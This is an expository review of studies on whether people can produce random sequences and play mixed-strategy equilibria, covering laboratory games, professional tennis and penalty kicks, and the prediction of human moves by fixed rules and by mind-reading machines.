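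This evidence is thin. All 216 sequences come from the same nine people, most of whom stayed below 84. A maximum also depends on the number of sequences. Suppose that 6 in 216 sequences exceed 84 whoever the opponent is, and that nine people each play the computer three times. If the sequences are independent, there is a 47% chance that none of these 27 will exceed 84, so a difference between the two maxima could easily arise by luck.

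Kim and colleagues propose that when one player leans towards rock, the other begins to favour paper, which makes rock a bad choice and pushes the first player back towards an even mix. In their data, a player's moves did become slightly more even after the opponent had countered that player's recent favourite. But the effect was tiny. On average, people countered the favourite between 33.6% and 34.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. The researchers also shifted one player's moves in time so that they no longer lined up with the other's. The real matches showed no reliable advantage over these shifted ones, except in stretches where the opponent's moves were clearly lopsided.

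### A mistaken idea of chance

People may produce too many switches because they think a coin switches that often. We can test this by asking them to judge sequences instead of producing them, which removes most of the difficulty of production. In *Making Sense of Randomness*, Falk and Konold (1997) argue that judgements are the better guide to people's concept of randomness. They find that people make the same error when judging as when producing, and see sequences that switch too often as the most random.

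Wagenaar had already called for this comparison, and the few results he could find were divided. In two experiments people correctly identified the random sequences, but one used alternatives that were obviously not random and the other was described without data. In three others, including his own, people preferred sequences with too many switches.

Recent evidence strongly supports the explanation that people have a mistaken idea of what randomness looks like. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that wrote theories of human judgement, designed experiments to tell them apart and recruited participants online. In one series of experiments, 359 people made 23,104 choices about which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. They favoured sequences that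 switched between heads and tails more often than a fair coin would, choosing them 66% of the time.

The system started with four theories from the literature and produced more complicated models that predicted the choices much better than any of the four. In the best model, people share the same general error but differ in its details. Each person has their own ideal alternation rate and penalises a sequence for departing from it, for having unequal numbers of heads and tails, and for containing a long streak.

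A mistaken idea of randomness is unlikely to be the whole problem. Angelike and Musch explained randomness to their participants and checked that they had understood the task, but could still recognise most of the resulting sequences as human-made. Neuringer's students at first switched too rarely, probably because it is easy to hit the same key several times in quick succession. If they had believed that a coin switches more than it does, and had acted on that belief, they would have switched too often.

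### Memory and the urge to balance

A person who could forget every earlier move would have no trouble making the next one independent of them. But limited memory causes trouble when people also try to choose each option equally often. Wagenaar credits an early version of this idea to work from the 1950s and 1960s, and Rapoport and Budescu built a model around it in *Randomization in Individual Choice Behavior* (1997).

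In their model, the person remembers only the last few items and tries to make this short stretch look like a fair sample, with about as many heads as tails. In the strictest version of such a rule, a player who remembers, say, four moves counts the heads and tails among them and chooses whichever has appeared less often. After H H T H, the next move must be tails. After H T T H, the counts are equal, so the player picks heads or tails with equal probability.

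In the long run this player shows heads half the time, switches 60% of the time and never makes a run longer than three. With a memory of only two moves, the player would switch two-thirds of the time and never make a run longer than two. A shorter memory produces more switching, even though the player's idea of fairness hasn't changed. Real people are surely not this strict, but the example shows how the reasonable-sounding goal of equal numbers produces a pattern when someone pursues it over a short stretch.

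The model predicts that people will switch less if they can see more of their earlier moves. Wong and colleagues mention experiments in which sequences became more independent when people could see what they had produced. However, these people also had detailed instructions, which alone might explain the improvement.

### The effort of suppressing habits

Another explanation is that producing random sequences takes executive control, the ability to hold on to a goal and suppress habitual responses. Someone who has just said "four" will think of "five" next, and has to reject it often enough, but not always. Doing this every second or so is tiring. Angelike and Musch cite experiments in which people who made random sequences while doing a second task did worse at both. They also report that people with schizophrenia or brain injuries produce more neighbouring pairs, such as 7-6 or 4-5, than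 healthy people, and that the ability to produce random-looking sequences peaks at about age 25 and declines more steeply from about 60.

These findings are hard to explain by a mistaken idea of randomness alone, since a second task shouldn't change what people believe about coins. People also make two types of error, and there is no good reason to expect both to have the same cause. Trying to balance the outcomes makes a sequence too even, while failing to suppress habits fills it with familiar sequences and easy movements. The digits in order and Neuringer's repeated keypresses are errors of habit, and the shortage of long runs in coin tosses looks more like balancing.

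The effect of training is hard to explain with any theory that treats the limit as fixed. Neuringer's students improved after a few hours of practice, although their memory and powers of concentration hadn't changed. They may have learned a better idea of randomness, as Neuringer suggests, or a less demanding way to produce random sequences, and his experiments don't separate the two.

### Is it really a mistake?

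Some researchers reply that people's sequences accurately reflect the randomness they have seen. Yaakov Kareev argued in the early 1990s that people try to produce typical short sequences, and that these switch more than half the time. For example, two heads and two tails can be arranged in six ways, and on average two-thirds of the neighbouring pairs in them differ. The average over all 16 sequences of four tosses is exactly half, so the argument works only if people treat balanced sequences as typical.

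*Perceptions of randomness* (Hahn and Warren, 2009) presents a different argument based on limited experience. If someone watches 20 tosses of a fair coin through a window that shows four at a time, the window has 17 positions. Each of the 16 possible patterns is equally likely at each position, so each appears 17/16 = 1.0625 times on average. But the chance of seeing a pattern at least once differs between patterns. *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception* (Warren, Gostoli and colleagues, 2017) reports that four zeros in a row appear somewhere in about 47% of such sequences, while three zeros followed by a one appear in about 75%.

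The averages can be equal because streaks come in clumps. Five zeros in a row contain the pattern 0000 twice, and six contain it three times, but 0001 can't overlap with itself. Sequences that contain 0000 contain it more than twice on average, compared with about 1.4 times for 0001. Someone who remembers only whether a pattern appeared will therefore think long streaks are rare.

Warren and colleagues tested this with 12 students, who watched 600 random digits in blocks of 20 and then produced 600 of their own. When the researchers counted every occurrence of a pattern, they found the usual bias, with runs of four appearing about 0.7 times per block rather than the 1.06 expected by chance. But when they counted only whether each pattern appeared at least once in a block, the students' results closely followed those of a truly random source, with a correlation of 0.971 across the 16 patterns.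 Simulated sources that were even slightly biased had noticeably lower correlations.

This makes a good case that people know more about random sequences than the older experiments suggested, but it doesn't make their own sequences any safer in a game. After three zeros, a fair coin is equally likely to complete 0000 or 0001, however likely each is to appear somewhere in 20 tosses. An opponent who has just seen a player make three identical moves only needs to predict the next one, and can profit if the player usually breaks the streak. The same objection applies to Hahn and Warren's argument that the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails becomes more likely after a series of heads, is a less serious error than it seems. Sun, Tweney and Wang disputed that part of their account, and Hahn and Warren defended it in *Why three heads are a better bet than four* (2010).

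A limited window on experience also can't explain why people do worse when they have to attend to a second task. It could explain where the wrong idea of randomness comes from, in which case it would add to the first explanation more than compete with the others. Prystawski and colleagues included it among the four starting theories of people's judgements in their experiments, where more complicated models outperformed it.

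### How much of the next move does a pattern give away?

The player who balances the last four moves shows strong sequential dependence, meaning that earlier moves influence the next one. An observer who has worked out the rule can predict the next move with certainty when the count of heads and tails is uneven, which happens in 40% of rounds. The observer can only guess in the other 60%, and so is right 70% of the time overall. An opponent in matching pennies who knew the rule would therefore win 40 cents a round on average. A less attentive opponent who expects a switch every time would be right in 60% of rounds and win an average of 20 cents.

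Nobody who sees only the moves can predict more than 70% of them correctly in the long run, because the rule doesn't determine the move when there is a tie. The best description of this player is a stochastic model in which the probability of heads is 0, ½ or 1, depending on the last four moves. A deterministic model would also have to predict a single move in each tied round, and it would be wrong in half of them.

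So a failed test of randomness shows that the next move depends on the history, but not how strongly. A longer memory can even make a player easier to predict. The strict balancer looks less random with a memory of two moves than with a memory of four, because it alternates 67% of the time instead of 60%. But with a memory of two, an observer who knows the rule predicts the next move correctly only two-thirds of the time, slightly less often than with a memory of four.

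Passing the tests doesn't settle the question of determinism either. Neuringer points out that a student could pass by memorising a long list of random numbers or by working through an equation, as a pseudo-random generator does. He suggests that people have an internal source of variability which training can shape, and that even an observer who knew everything about a person's genes, surroundings and past could not predict individual responses better than chance. His experiments can't confirm this, because the generator his students learned to imitate was itself a deterministic formula with a seed.

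## Do players mix as equilibrium requires when something is at stake?

Equilibrium in a repeated game requires players to choose each move with the right frequency and independently of earlier moves. In experiments with money at stake, groups often come close to the right frequencies, but many individuals don't, and many also choose moves that depend on earlier ones. Professional athletes do better, although researchers disagree about how much.

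### O'Neill's card game

One of the laboratory results closest to equilibrium came from a card game in Barry O'Neill's *Nonmetric Test of the Minimax Theory of Two-Person Zerosum Games* (1987). (In games of pure conflict, a minimax strategy is the same as an equilibrium strategy.) Each player has an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both show a card at the same time. Player 1 wins if both show the joker, or if neither does and their cards differ. Player 2 wins otherwise. O'Neill had 25 pairs play 105 rounds each, and the winner of each round got a nickel.

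Suppose player 1 shows the joker with probability j and the three number cards equally often. If player 2 shows the joker, player 1 wins with probability j. If player 2 shows a number card, player 1 wins by showing either of the other two numbers, which happens with probability 2(1 − j)/3. These probabilities are equal only when j = 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.4 for player 2, so in equilibrium both show the joker 40% of the time.

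O'Neill's 50 players showed the joker 39% of the time on average, but individual rates ranged from 16% to 72%, according to the player-by-player figures in Walker and Wooders's *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001). Over 105 rounds, someone following the equilibrium should have a 95% chance of showing it between about 30% and 50% of the time.

The sequences of choices fit equilibrium less well. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed O'Neill's data and found strong evidence that players' choices depended on earlier ones. Walker and Wooders tested this by counting runs. They rejected independence for 15 of the 50 players, when chance alone would produce only two or three rejections. Thirteen of the 15 switched between jokers and number cards too often, which is the same error people make when they try to imitate coin tosses.

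Brown and Rosenthal also found that several players responded to their opponent's past moves, and that experience brought nobody closer to equilibrium. They thought the players did not believe their opponents were playing the equilibrium. Players who think an opponent has habits have good reason to study them and adjust, which makes their own moves depend on the history. If Brown and Rosenthal are right, some of the dependence comes from this adjustment rather than from a failure to be random.

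In *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, Shachat (2002) spared players of O'Neill's game from having to randomise themselves. They filled a box with 100 cards in any mixture they liked, and a random draw from the box decided their move. Their mixtures still did not match the equilibrium, so an inability to randomise can't be the only reason players depart from it.

*Minimax Play by Teams* (Okano, 2008) compared 18 pairs of individuals with 18 pairs of two-person teams, whose members talked to each other, over 132 rounds of the game. Teams played the cards at frequencies closer to equilibrium than individuals did. They also won about equally often with each card, as equilibrium requires, while individuals did not. But the moves of both teams and individuals depended on earlier ones, which equilibrium rules out.

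### Could opponents exploit the patterns?

Some of O'Neill's players clearly missed opportunities to win more often. In one pair, player 2 showed the joker in 72% of rounds. Player 1 could have won about 72% of the time by always showing the joker too, at least until player 2 changed strategy. Player 1 showed it in only a third of rounds and won 42%.

Sequential patterns are harder to exploit because the opponent has to identify the pattern first. In *Cognitive load and mixed strategies*, Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues (2016) had 130 students play 100 rounds of hide-and-seek against computer programs, some of which looked for patterns. In each round, the student chose up or down, and the computer tried to guess which. The student got nothing if the guess was correct, and otherwise got one point for up or two for down. In equilibrium, the student chooses up with probability two-thirds, which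 guarantees an average of 0.67 points a round whatever the computer does.

Against the programs that looked for patterns, students chose down about 55% of the time instead of 33%. A program that guessed "down" every time would have held them to about 0.45 points a round until they noticed. The actual programs were less effective. After a few opening rounds, they played the equilibrium half the time and tried to exploit a particular habit the other half. Against a program that responded to their last four choices, students averaged 0.60 points while remembering a one-digit number and 0.66 while remembering a six-digit number. Another program looked for a tendency to repeat winning choices and change losing ones, or to do the reverse. Students averaged over 0.70 points against it, which is more than the equilibrium guarantees and is possible because a program that responds to the wrong pattern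 can itself be exploited.

Duffy and colleagues had students remember numbers to test whether people mix badly because they lack mental resources. People make worse random sequences when they have a second task, so remembering six digits should make play more patterned. The study found no clear effect on frequencies or independence. Students switched between up and down in 49.5% of rounds with six digits and 48.0% with one.

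This is weak evidence that memory doesn't matter. Only 76 students played the pattern-seeking programs with six digits to remember and 53 with one, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The overall switching rates also combine two opposite differences. With six digits to remember, students switched more often against the program that tracked their last four choices (53% compared with 45%) and less often against the other (46% compared with 51%). Students' earnings rose over the rounds only when they had one digit to remember, which suggests that memory helps people learn about an opponent.

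### A computer that plays the equilibrium

In *How do people play against Nash opponents in games*, Shachat and Swarthout (2008) removed the threat of exploitation. Sixty students played 200 rounds of a game in pairs. After 23 rounds, a computer secretly replaced each student's opponent and played that opponent's equilibrium mix from then on. Half the students played a pursuit game, in which the pursuer wins one point from the evader if both go left, two if both go right, and nothing if they go different ways. In equilibrium, each player goes left two-thirds of the time. The other students could take one point for certain or gamble on two or nothing, and in equilibrium they would gamble half the time.

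In the last 100 rounds, 41 of the 60 students chose moves with frequencies inconsistent with equilibrium, and 26 failed a test of independence. Most of these 26 repeated moves too often, whereas the usual error is to switch too often.

None of this lowered the students' average payoff, because both actions are equally good against an opponent's equilibrium mix. The computer's moves also didn't depend on past play, so this was true after every possible history. A pursuer who went left a hundred times in a row would do as well on average as one who mixed perfectly, so the students had no reason to change.

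Shachat and Swarthout conclude that a mixed equilibrium is not self-enforcing, and suggest that auditors and firms will also mix badly. The first conclusion is right if it means that a player has no incentive to move to the equilibrium when the opponent is already playing it. But people who cheat on their taxes do react to predictable audits, and an experiment in which players lose nothing by being predictable can't show how auditors behave when predictability hurts them.

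### Periods of pure and mixed play

A player who chooses actions with the wrong frequencies may be mixing in the wrong proportions or using different strategies in different periods. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2014), in *A hidden Markov model for the detection of pure and mixed strategy*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. They had 110 students play the same two games for 200 rounds against computers that played the equilibrium strategy. This time the students knew they were playing a computer, but not how it chose.

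A hidden Markov model assumes that a player is always in one of a few states that the observer can't see. For the pursuit game, the states were always going right, mixing evenly, going left two-thirds of the time (the equilibrium mix) and always going left. After each round, the player stays in the same state or moves to another with fixed probabilities. The researchers estimated these probabilities from the moves. Ten lefts in a row, for example, have a probability of only 1.7% under the equilibrium mix, so they are strong evidence for "always left". These are the shares of time that players would spend in each state in the long run, according to the estimates:

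| | Always right | Even mix | Equilibrium mix | Always left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pursuers** | 5% | 27% | 55% | 13% |
| **Evaders** | 18% | 39% | 36% | 8% |

Players tended to stay with a strategy for several rounds. A pursuer using the equilibrium mix had a 94% chance of using it again in the next round, so the average stay was about 16 rounds. The average stay for "always left" was about four rounds.

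The model is stochastic, but that doesn't prove that people randomise. Suppose a player strictly alternates between left and right. None of the four states describes alternation, so the model would assign most of these moves to the even mix, although every one is predictable. "Mixed" here means that the player didn't keep making the same move for long. The researchers also chose the four strategies in advance. When they estimated the probabilities from the data instead, most were close to the chosen values, but the evaders' "always right" state included about 15% lefts.

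### Wins and losses

People may also become more or less predictable from one round to the next. In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, Kikumoto and Mayr studied this using a version of matching pennies in which a "fox" tries to match the choice of a "rabbit". In most experiments, players faced simulated opponents that switched between the two options at a fixed rate, such as 20% or 80%, but otherwise chose randomly.

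A fox who has just won against an opponent that switches 80% of the time should switch too, because the opponent will probably move to the other option. After a loss, the fox should stay put, because the opponent will probably move to the fox's option. So the more often an opponent switches, the more often players who understand it should switch after wins, and the less often after losses.

After wins, players switched more often against opponents that switched more. After losses, the opponent's switching rate had much less effect, and players switched about half the time. This happened in experiments with 52, 40, 44 and 25 people. Giving players a full second after each result instead of 0.3 seconds made no difference. Among 47 pairs of people playing each other, the opponent's switching rate had almost no effect after a loss.

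The brain recordings in the 25-person experiment fit this explanation. Electrical activity at the front of the head carried information about the opponent after both wins and losses, but after losses it had largely faded within about 0.4 seconds.

Kikumoto and Mayr describe play after losses as stochastic and "memory-free" because choices depended less than after wins on the opponent's overall switching rate and on both players' last three decisions to switch or stay. Unmeasured influences could still have determined these choices. Either way, a model that gives every round the same amount of noise will understate how predictable choices are after wins and overstate it after losses.

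Random play after a loss might protect players from being outguessed, but here, players who relied less on what they knew about the opponent after losses won fewer rounds overall, even against other people.

### Professional tennis

Tennis professionals have practised for years and have far more to gain from winning than student volunteers, who play for small sums and have an hour or two to learn a new game. Walker and Wooders collected 3,026 first serves from ten matches at top tournaments, most of them finals. In their model, the server chooses left or right while the receiver guesses which, and the payoff is the chance of winning the point. That chance depends on who is serving and from which side of the court, so each match contains four separate games.

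Nobody can calculate the equilibrium frequencies, because the exact payoffs are unknown. But in equilibrium a server must win equally often serving left and right, because otherwise they would gain by serving more often to the more successful side. Servers won 64% of points after serving left and 65% after serving right. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the 40 games, whereas chance alone should produce two. O'Neill's students did far worse on the same test, with significant differences for 10 of 50 players.

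A test's failure to reject equilibrium play is informative only if the test would probably have detected a departure from it. In an example that Walker and Wooders constructed to resemble their data, the receiver should guess left two-thirds of the time. If receivers guess left only half the time, the server wins 68.5% of points in one direction and 61% in the other. With 40 such games, the main test has a 58% chance of detecting this difference. If receivers guess left 60% of the time, the chance is only 8.5%, according to Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, which is barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. Some individual games also provide almost no information. At Wimbledon in 1974, Ken Rosewall sent 70 of 75 first serves from one side of the court to the left, and the other five are too few to estimate a win rate reliably.

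Gauriot and colleagues addressed this problem with a more sensitive test and ball-tracking data on 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches. With about 7,000 games of 30 serves each, the test has an 85% chance of detecting receivers who guess left 65% of the time instead of 66.7%. It still found no sign of unequal win rates in the men's 226,298 first serves.

The result for the 110,886 first serves by women was borderline. The test includes a random element, so the researchers ran it 10,000 times on the same data, and it rejected equal win rates in 45% of the runs. Win rates were equal when the receiver ranked in the top half of the women in the data, but not when she ranked lower. The receiver's rank matters because her guesses determine whether both directions are equally good for the server.

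### Do the serves form a pattern?

Tennis players do worse at making each serve independent of the last. Walker and Wooders found that servers changed direction too often for random play (p = 0.001), and Gauriot and colleagues confirmed this for both men and women. The correlation between the directions of consecutive first serves averaged −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. At those correlations, a server who goes left and right equally often would switch about 54% of the time among men and 57.5% among women. These figures are probably slightly too high, because short random sequences have a small negative correlation on average (about −0.03 for 30 serves). Higher-ranked men had weaker patterns than lower-ranked men, but rank made no difference among women.

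A receiver who always expected a switch would therefore gain only a small advantage. Knowing the server's favourite direction is often more useful. In Walker and Wooders' data, always predicting the direction each server used more often from that side of the court would have been right for 63% of serves, although that direction is known only in hindsight. This is consistent with equilibrium, which rarely requires an even split in tennis.

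Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, dispute both of the usual conclusions. They argue that dependence between serves is compatible with equilibrium, because having just served to a spot may make the server better at hitting it again, or the receiver better at returning the ball from there. Either effect would change the payoffs for the next serve, and so the best mixture.

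They also reject equal win rates for most of the elite players they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They included serves aimed at the receiver's body, took account of the score and the last two first serves, and had about ten times as many serves for each pair of opponents as Walker and Wooders. They estimate that better choices of serve direction would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. Small gains on each point add up over a game. Raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62%.

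The estimate for Nadal assumes that Djokovic wouldn't adapt. Anderson and colleagues advise against using their best strategies, because these involve no randomness and a receiver would eventually learn them. They also calculated mixed strategies that are harder to detect and still improve on actual play. Their rejection of equilibrium doesn't depend on the receiver failing to adapt, since the win rates differ in the serves players already hit. But combining serves from several matches can make win rates look unequal even if they were equal in every match. This can happen if a player serves better on some days and also prefers a different direction on those days. Gauriot and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing serves only within a match, which leaves few serves in each comparison.

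### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in football is close to matching pennies, since the goalkeeper usually must choose a side before seeing where the ball goes. In *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous* (2002), Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues. Gauriot and colleagues report that the overall pattern fitted the theory. For example, kickers aimed for the centre more often than goalkeepers stayed there. Among the 27 kickers with at least five penalties, five had success rates that differed significantly across directions at the 10% level, compared with 2.7 expected by chance.

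*Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) uses data on 1,417 penalty kicks and focuses on the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who were each involved in at least 30. Only two of the kickers had success rates that differed significantly between the two sides at the 5% level, and about one would be expected by chance. The kickers' choices of side were also independent of their earlier choices, so as a group they are the first players discussed here to pass both tests.

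Thirty penalties are a small sample for judging one kicker. Suppose a kicker scores 90% of the time on one side and 70% on the other, and takes 15 kicks to each. A standard test would detect this difference less than a third of the time. Combining the results for all kickers helps, and Palacios-Huerta reports that the tests have substantial power. Gauriot and colleagues object that a kicker faces a different goalkeeper almost every time, so the kicks don't all belong to the same game.

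Independence may also be easier to achieve in penalties than in tennis. A player who took 30 penalties in the five years of the study took one every two months on average, while a tennis player makes about 30 comparable serves in a few hours. People who try to balance their recent choices have much less to balance if their last choice was weeks ago and against a different opponent.

### Does the skill carry into the laboratory?

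If professionals have learned a general skill of being unpredictable, they should also mix well in an unfamiliar game. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported this in *Experientia Docet* (2008), where professional footballers played abstract games in the laboratory, including O'Neill's. The players came close to the equilibrium, and according to Okano, their choices were independent of earlier ones.

Levitt, List and Reiley could not replicate the result in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2010), and Wooders argued in *Does Experience Teach?* (2010) that even Palacios-Huerta and Volij's own data were inconsistent with equilibrium. The case for a general skill is therefore weak, but the evidence from tennis and football doesn't depend on there being one. Professionals may mix well in their own sport because they have spent years facing opponents who punish mistakes in that game,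 and a card game in a laboratory offers them neither the practice nor the same incentive.

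## How well do fixed rules predict the next move?

Card players and tennis servers both switch too often, so an observer can predict their next move slightly better than chance. Tagiew, who prefers deterministic models for such predictions, tested them on two sets of recorded choices.

### The argument for determinism

Tagiew starts from the premise that people can't produce random sequences. If every supposedly random choice depends on earlier ones, a model that treats each choice as a draw from fixed probabilities ignores information that could be used to predict it.

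He also objects to the usual way of modelling players, in which researchers turn a psychological theory into a model with adjustable parameters and fit the parameters to the data. The theory then determines what kind of pattern they can find. Tagiew instead gave the recorded choices to general-purpose learning algorithms, assuming only that some function connects the recent history to the next choice. The function can be a list of if-then rules, a decision tree or a complicated formula. He expected a short stretch of history to be enough because people have limited memories. This approach can find habits that no theorist has thought of.

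### Ten students playing rock-paper-scissors

In Tagiew's first dataset, ten computer science students played rock-paper-scissors in pairs over a computer network. Each student played two sets of 30 rounds, with six seconds to choose each gesture, and earned two cents for a win and one for a draw. The algorithms needed three earlier rounds to predict a gesture, so they could be tested on 540 of the 600 decisions.

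Tagiew split the data into ten parts and tested 45 learning algorithms on each part after training them on the other nine, a method called cross-validation. The best algorithm predicted 251 of the 540 moves correctly (46.48%). Random guessing would get about 180 right.

The simplest algorithm searched for the best rule based on a single input and found the one quoted earlier (paper follows rock, and so on), which fits 233 of the 540 decisions, or 43.15%. This rule alone therefore accounts for most of the improvement over guessing.

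These results are very unlikely to be pure luck if the 540 decisions are independent, since even the simple rule's success rate is almost five standard errors above one third. But only ten students made those decisions, 54 each. If two of them had followed the rule in every round and the other eight had played at random, the rule would have fitted about 252 decisions, more than it did. So we can't tell from the total whether the habit was widespread or was strong in just one or two students.

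The best algorithm's lead over the simple rule is less certain. Suppose all 45 algorithms had a true accuracy of 43%. Their results would still differ by luck, and if these differences were independent, the best of the 45 would score about 48% on average. Algorithms tested on the same moves tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect, but selecting the best of 45 results could still easily explain a lead of three percentage points. Tagiew also found that looking back more or fewer than three rounds made the predictions worse, so three rounds may have come out best partly by luck.

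Tagiew kept the 540 records in order when he divided them into ten parts, so each part held 54 decisions, the same number that each student made. If the file listed the students one after another, the algorithm was always tested on a student whose choices it had never seen. That would count in Tagiew's favour, because it is harder than predicting more moves by the same person.

Tagiew also compares his best result with that of a stochastic model by Davide Marchiori and Massimo Warglien, a neural network that learns from regret about past choices. He says his result is about 1% better. In 540 decisions, one percentage point is five or six moves, and the margin of error is about four points in either direction, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer either kind of model.

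### Why bargaining is easier to predict

Tagiew's second dataset comes from Colored Trails, a computer game in which one player proposes an exchange and the other accepts or refuses it. Refusing leaves both payoffs unchanged. The data contain 371 replies by 25 people. Accepting would have changed the responder's payoff by between -$1.35 and +$1.45, and in 160 cases would have left it unchanged.

Several algorithms correctly predicted 354 of the 371 replies (95.42%). Tagiew contrasts this with the 72% that Ya'akov Gal and Avi Pfeffer reported for their stochastic model of the same game. This is his best evidence. The difference is far too large to be explained by luck or by picking the best of 35 algorithms, unlike the 1% difference in rock-paper-scissors.

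The 95% figure is still hard to judge because Tagiew doesn't report how many of the 371 replies were refusals. If people had refused 80% of the proposals, predicting "refuse" every time would be right 80% of the time. The comparison with 72% also doesn't show that determinism made the predictions more accurate, because Gal and Pfeffer's model differs from Tagiew's algorithms in its structure and assumptions as well as in its use of probabilities. A better stochastic model might have reached 95% too.

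Tagiew reports that a rule produced by one algorithm fits 95.15% of the data. Under this rule, responders refuse a proposal if accepting it would neither change their own payoff nor improve the proposer's. In equilibrium, responders should accept only proposals that increase their own payoff, but the rule suggests that they also accepted some that left it unchanged and helped the proposer. As Tagiew words it, the rule doesn't cover proposals that would lower the responder's payoff. It predicts that responders accept these losses if it means that they accept every proposal it doesn't have them refuse. If it makes no prediction about those other proposals, any reply to them would fit.

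The large difference between the two games is to be expected. A responder who can gain a dollar by accepting has an obvious reason to accept, and gains nothing by being unpredictable. The spectator also sees the proposal, which is probably most of what the responder is thinking about. In rock-paper-scissors, the best gesture depends on the opponent's gesture, which nobody can see in advance. Success at predicting replies to proposals is therefore weak evidence of how predictable people are when they have a reason to hide their next move.

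### Mind-reading machines

Half a century before Tagiew, engineers at Bell Laboratories built machines that used rules based on short histories to play matching pennies against the engineers' colleagues. Hagelbarger (1956), in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, described his machine as a step towards computers that could adapt to a changing environment. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing machines*, explain how it worked and how Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, simplified it.

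Hagelbarger's machine classified each situation by whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its move, and whether it had won the last round. This gives eight possible situations. For each, a counter that ran from −3 to +3 tracked whether repeating or changing would have won more often. The limits kept old rounds from outweighing recent ones.

If the machine had won the last two times it was in a given situation, it followed the counter. If it had won only one of them, it followed the counter with odds of three to one. If it had lost both, it chose at random.

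Shannon's machine used about half as many relays (electrical switches). It described the eight situations from the human's point of view and stored only what the human had done the last two times in each. If the human had repeated their move both times, or changed it both times, the machine predicted that they would do the same again. Otherwise it played at random.

Shannon remarked in a 1953 memo, quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, that the machine's way of playing the game was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's than to von Neumann's. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a boy wins a similar guessing game by working out how his opponents think.

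Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds (53.3%), according to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). A machine that guessed at random would almost never do so well over that many rounds, so people clearly had habits that the machine could capture with eight situations. But those habits gave the machine only about one extra win every thirty rounds.

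When the engineers connected the two machines, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues got a similar result in software, where Shannon's machine won all ten matches of 200 rounds. They also wrote a program that looks for the longest earlier stretch of play matching the most recent rounds, and it beat both machines on average. These matches measure how well the machines predict each other. The program also usually beat people, but Breazu and colleagues do not give those scores because they varied too much from person to person.

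Tian and colleagues built a modern successor and tested it on 30 volunteers, who each played 150 rounds against it and another 150 against a program that chose at random. The volunteers didn't know there were two programs. The successor beat 27 of the 30, while the random program broke about even on average.

Beating 90% of people and winning 53% of rounds are much closer results than they seem, because a small advantage in each round adds up to a reliable advantage over a match. A program that wins between 55% and 56% of rounds will finish ahead in about nine out of ten matches of 150 rounds.

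The successor's model of people is stochastic. It assumes that a person tends either to repeat or to change their last move, that these tendencies depend on the result of the last round, and that people switch between tendencies with probabilities that differ from person to person. The model starts without assuming values for these probabilities and updates its estimates after every round. Even when a person's current tendency is known, the model gives only a 95% chance that they will follow it.

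### Which habit, and how long a memory?

Tagiew's one-line rule could describe either of two habits, because he doesn't specify whether "after rock" refers to the player's own last gesture or the opponent's. The difference shows when the result of the last round is taken into account:

| Last round | Prediction from the player's own gesture | Prediction from the opponent's gesture |
|---|---|---|
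| Won with paper against rock | Scissors | Paper |
| Drew with rock against rock | Paper | Paper |
| Lost with scissors against rock | Rock | Paper |

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player follows the rule of choosing whatever beats the last gesture. If that means the player's own last gesture, the rule predicts a change after every round. If it means the opponent's, the rule predicts that winners will repeat their move and losers will change, a habit known as win-stay, lose-shift. A 2014 study of the game by Zhijian Wang, Bin Xu and Hai-Jun Zhou explained players' behaviour by their responses to wins, losses and draws.

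Win-stay, lose-shift alone is not a deterministic model of this game, because a losing player can shift to either of two moves and the rule doesn't specify a move after a draw. Tagiew's rule, if it refers to the opponent's gesture, covers both cases because the player always chooses the move that would have won the last round. Matching pennies has only two moves and no draws, so win-stay, lose-shift alone predicts a single move in every round after the first.

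A player may also use much more history than the last round. *A Dynamic ACT-R Model of Simple Games* models rock-paper-scissors players with ACT-R, a psychological theory of memory and reasoning written as a computer program. The model stores sequences of moves in memory and predicts the opponent's next move by retrieving the most active sequence. Memories in ACT-R become more active with use and fade over time. Suppose the opponent has just played rock and then paper. If scissors has often come next in the past and other moves rarely have, the model will predict scissors and play rock.

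Tagiew calls this model almost deterministic, because it predicts random behaviour only at the start of a match, and reports that an artificial player based on it beat people. But *A Dynamic ACT-R Model of Simple Games* also examines how the model performs with different amounts of noise. The model always retrieves the most active sequence unless noise is added, which sometimes makes it retrieve a slightly less active one. The same memories can then lead to different moves, so whether the model is deterministic depends on how the researcher sets the noise.

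Even without noise, the model could look random to someone who sees only the last three rounds. It uses memories from the whole match, so it may respond differently to the same six gestures early and late in the match. This could explain some of the moves that Tagiew's algorithms failed to predict, though the rest may or may not be random. His finding that longer histories made predictions worse doesn't rule out this explanation, because 540 decisions were already too few to cover every possible three-round history.

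### Accuracy and log loss

Tagiew scored his algorithms by accuracy, the percentage of moves they predicted correctly. Accuracy can't show whether a stochastic model would be better, because a stochastic model achieves its highest accuracy by always predicting its most probable move, which makes its predictions deterministic. If the simple rule's 43.15% were instead the probability of paper after rock, with the other two moves equally likely, a spectator who always predicted paper would be right 43% of the time. One who drew predictions at random with the same probabilities would be right only 35% of the time. So a stochastic model can describe a player correctly even though the best single guess is always the same.

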